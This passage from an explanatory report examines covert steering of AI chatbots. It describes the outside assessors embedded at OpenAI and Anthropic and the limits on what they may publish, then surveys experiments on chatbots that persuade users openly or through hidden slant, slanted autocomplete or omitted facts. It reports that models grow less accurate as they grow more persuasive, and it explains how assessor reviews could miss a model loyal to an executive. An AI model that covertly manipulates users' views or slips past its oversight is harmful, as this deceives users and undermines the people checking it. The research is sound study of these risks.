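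OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it may publish |
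|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation are | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

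Goodfire studies the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's researchers. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Critics doubt that assessors who depend on a company's permission can restrain it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but this does not address friendships or the risk of dismissal.

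OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

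These assessors could make covert steering riskier, because they can see training records that no outside audit covers. But most of their announced work concerns models that act against their developer's wishes. A model loyal to the developer's chief executive might pass such a review, since it would be doing what the person in charge wanted. The ban on publishing results about internal models also leaves a serious gap, because a plot of the kind Kwon describes would start with those models.

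The rules on interviews may matter even more. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an executive had ordered a secret change, the first clue might well be an uneasy engineer's remark, and the executive's own company would decide whether to confirm it.

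## Whether steered answers change what people think and do

If covert steering got past a company's staff and outside assessors, the damage would depend on whether people believed the steered answers. Experiments can measure this by randomly assigning people a steered or an ordinary chatbot and comparing their views afterwards. A steered model can argue openly for one side, slant an answer or a writing suggestion without telling the user, or leave information out. Researchers have studied open argument the most and omission the least, even though omission is the main form of state censorship.

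### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. The researchers told each model which side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

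Persuasive conversations with versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 moved people's opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points, compared with having no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, down from 78%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate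 but no more persuasive.

A controller can persuade people without the largest model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open-weight Llama model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o. A party or religious movement could probably afford to do the same.

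For the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each talk briefly with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was above 10 points for a Massachusetts referendum on psychedelic drugs, presumably because fewer people had firm views about it. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in the United States, Canada and Poland, claims for right-wing candidates were less accurate than claims for left-wing ones. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

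A model with political leanings seems to have much less influence than one told to argue a side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy with models that either had instructions to argue one side or behaved as usual. The models with instructions moved opinion by more than 10 points. The researchers detected no effect from the others, and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. The inherited slants that audits find in many models may therefore change opinions little in a single conversation.

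### Slant that users don't know about

People might resist less when they don't know that a chatbot is taking sides. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or neither. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and they could revise their budget after talking to the model. Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

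The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations, such as security or fairness. About 54% of people who used a biased model recognized the bias, and they seemed to shift as much as those who didn't. The study was too small to confirm this, and it measured only immediate effects.

A slanted writing assistant can influence people who never ask it a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one answer wrote more in favour of it, and their own opinions shifted towards it too.

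Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two more experiments in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing and could add them to the essay by pressing a key (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). They ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested view on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The views of the about 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

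Roughly three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The second experiment covered four subjects, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some of the 1,097 participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. They did not measure how long the shift lasted.

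*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an AI assistant tend to stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the assistant's. They may then remember the argument as their own.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

All these experiments made sure that people encountered the slant, which may rarely happen in daily life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot. First, 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, it had secret instructions to argue against the views of 1,422 of them on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and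 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's views vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect. The hidden effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

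One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. That share would have been higher if the researchers hadn't added economic news and suggested topics to the home page halfway through. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even after Velez and colleagues adjusted for it. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

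The writing experiments found an effect about as large as that of the open conversation even though the slant was hidden, so secrecy alone can't explain why the eight-week campaign had such a weak effect. Someone writing an essay about standardized testing thinks about testing throughout and keeps receiving suggestions, while a chatbot that must avoid suspicion can add only a few sentences to a conversation about something else. This comparison is rough because the topics and participants also differed. A field experiment with a slanted writing tool would be more informative, but nobody appears to have run one.

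### When a warning helps

Warnings work better against a chatbot that argues than against a writing assistant. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants before a persuasive conversation that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This short notice cut the change in people's views by about 48%, without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. Also telling them which side the model would argue gave no detectable extra protection.

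How much a warning reduces a chatbot's influence depends on what it discloses. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label of this kind on 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. Nearly all participants already knew the chatbot was an AI, so the label added no new information. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

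A covert controller would not publish its instructions. But a school, a newspaper or a rival company could issue the general notice that Orchinik and Rand used, because it requires no knowledge of any controller's aims. People may become used to such notices and stop paying attention, which a single session can't show.

Suspecting a chatbot of bias can also make people reject accurate information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's beliefs. A politician who dislikes what a chatbot says about them could therefore gain from calling it biased, whether or not it is.

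### Facts that a model leaves out

No one appears to have published an experiment on how users' political views change when a chatbot omits facts. The audits of Chinese models show refusals, deflections and missing facts, but how these affect Chinese users is unknown.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people rate a chatbot much lower when it refuses a request than when it complies, though the drop is smaller when it explains the refusal. Those were safety refusals that users could see. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined how often assistants silently omit facts that matter for a decision because of a stored user preference. The omission rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 across five models. A web page can plant such a preference, so an outsider might be able to cause omissions too. But the study measured answers, not their effect on people. In the sponsored-book experiments, chatbots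 influenced choices partly by leaving things out, but they also praised the sponsored books, so the effect of omission alone is unclear.

The usual way of measuring persuasion, comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation, could easily miss the effect of omission. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a mayor, and it leaves out a factory explosion that the mayor's officials covered up. The user's opinion of the mayor doesn't change, so the comparison shows no effect. But if the full answer would have lowered that opinion by 20 points, the omission had a 20-point effect in the mayor's favor.

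A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive the full answer, the same answer without the key fact, or a refusal. A week later, the researchers would ask what people knew, what they thought of the mayor, and whether they had looked for information elsewhere. This would also test Yang and colleagues' argument that a fluent official account does more harm than a refusal.

### From an average shift to a number of people

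A small average effect can still involve many people. If the owner of a chatbot with 50 million adult users in the United States secretly had it argue for a policy in the way Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, their estimated shift of 1 percentage point would amount to 500,000 people. The estimate is very uncertain, with a statistical range from a loss of 800,000 supporters (1.6 points) to a gain of 1.85 million (3.7 points). It also averages over people whom the chatbot pushed towards the policy and people whom it pushed away, so a campaign in one direction might do better or worse.

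Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different totals:

| Assumption | Net number of people moved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 500,000 | Velez and colleagues' estimate |
| The steering stops, and 40% of the effect is left after a month | 200,000 | Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up |
| The subject is a presidential candidate, about whom people move a quarter as much | 125,000 | The gap between the *Nature* and *Science* results |
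| The owner uses a model that is 1.5 times as persuasive | 750,000 | Claude Sonnet 5 compared with DeepSeek V3.2 in a test by Velez and colleagues |
| A rival chatbot with 20 million other users pushes equally hard the other way | 300,000 | Invented |

Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly and found no clear sign that the effect grew, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the number of weeks. Repetition might still sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. People who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey shifted by 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 for those who had one within a week. People's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the comparison is only suggestive.

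Even without a rival chatbot, users hear about politics from friends, newspapers and campaigns, and a persuasive message has less effect if they soon hear a counterargument. Its effect could last longer on a subject that nobody else is discussing.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Pennsylvania has about 4% of the American population, so about 20,000 of the 500,000 would live there. Some of them wouldn't vote, and some would have changed their minds again by election day. An effect of this size could decide a very close election but would rarely change the result of others.

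Open persuasion would need to reach far fewer users to have the same total effect as the hidden campaign. If one conversation shifts support by 21 points, reaching about 5% of users would be enough. Even that may be difficult, because people rarely talk to chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

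### Paid participants and people who leave

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a political subject that the researchers had chosen. Daily users choose their own subjects and can close the window. The eight-week experiment suggests that this difference matters, since the same population moved by 0.36 standard deviations in one assigned conversation but hardly at all when people used the chatbot for their own purposes. Even that experiment paid people to hold ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than it would normally have.

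Companies have some advantages that the experimenters lacked. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, while a developer could also use post-training to make a model more persuasive. People may also trust a chatbot more after using it for years. A group that wants cultural change might be content to slowly shift which words and opinions seem normal, and an eight-week experiment is too short to detect that. None of the experimenters recorded how people voted.

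Another objection is that people will abandon a chatbot they find biased. In the eight-week experiment, people with the steered chatbot rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than the control group rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages, but the payments gave them a reason to stay.

The usual reply is that users can't leave over a slant they don't notice. Nearly half of the people given a biased model in Fisher and colleagues' study missed the slant, and most people in the writing experiments saw nothing wrong with the suggestions. The owner of an ordinary chatbot faces a trade-off, because arguments mild enough to go unnoticed persuade few people, and stronger ones are easier to spot. Autocomplete suggestions seem to avoid this trade-off, since they shifted people's views a good deal while appearing balanced.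 Leaving facts out may avoid it too, because users see nothing to object to.

Users who distrust a chatbot also need a better one to switch to. An American who distrusts Grok can switch to Claude within a minute, but the approved chatbots in China all follow the same rules.
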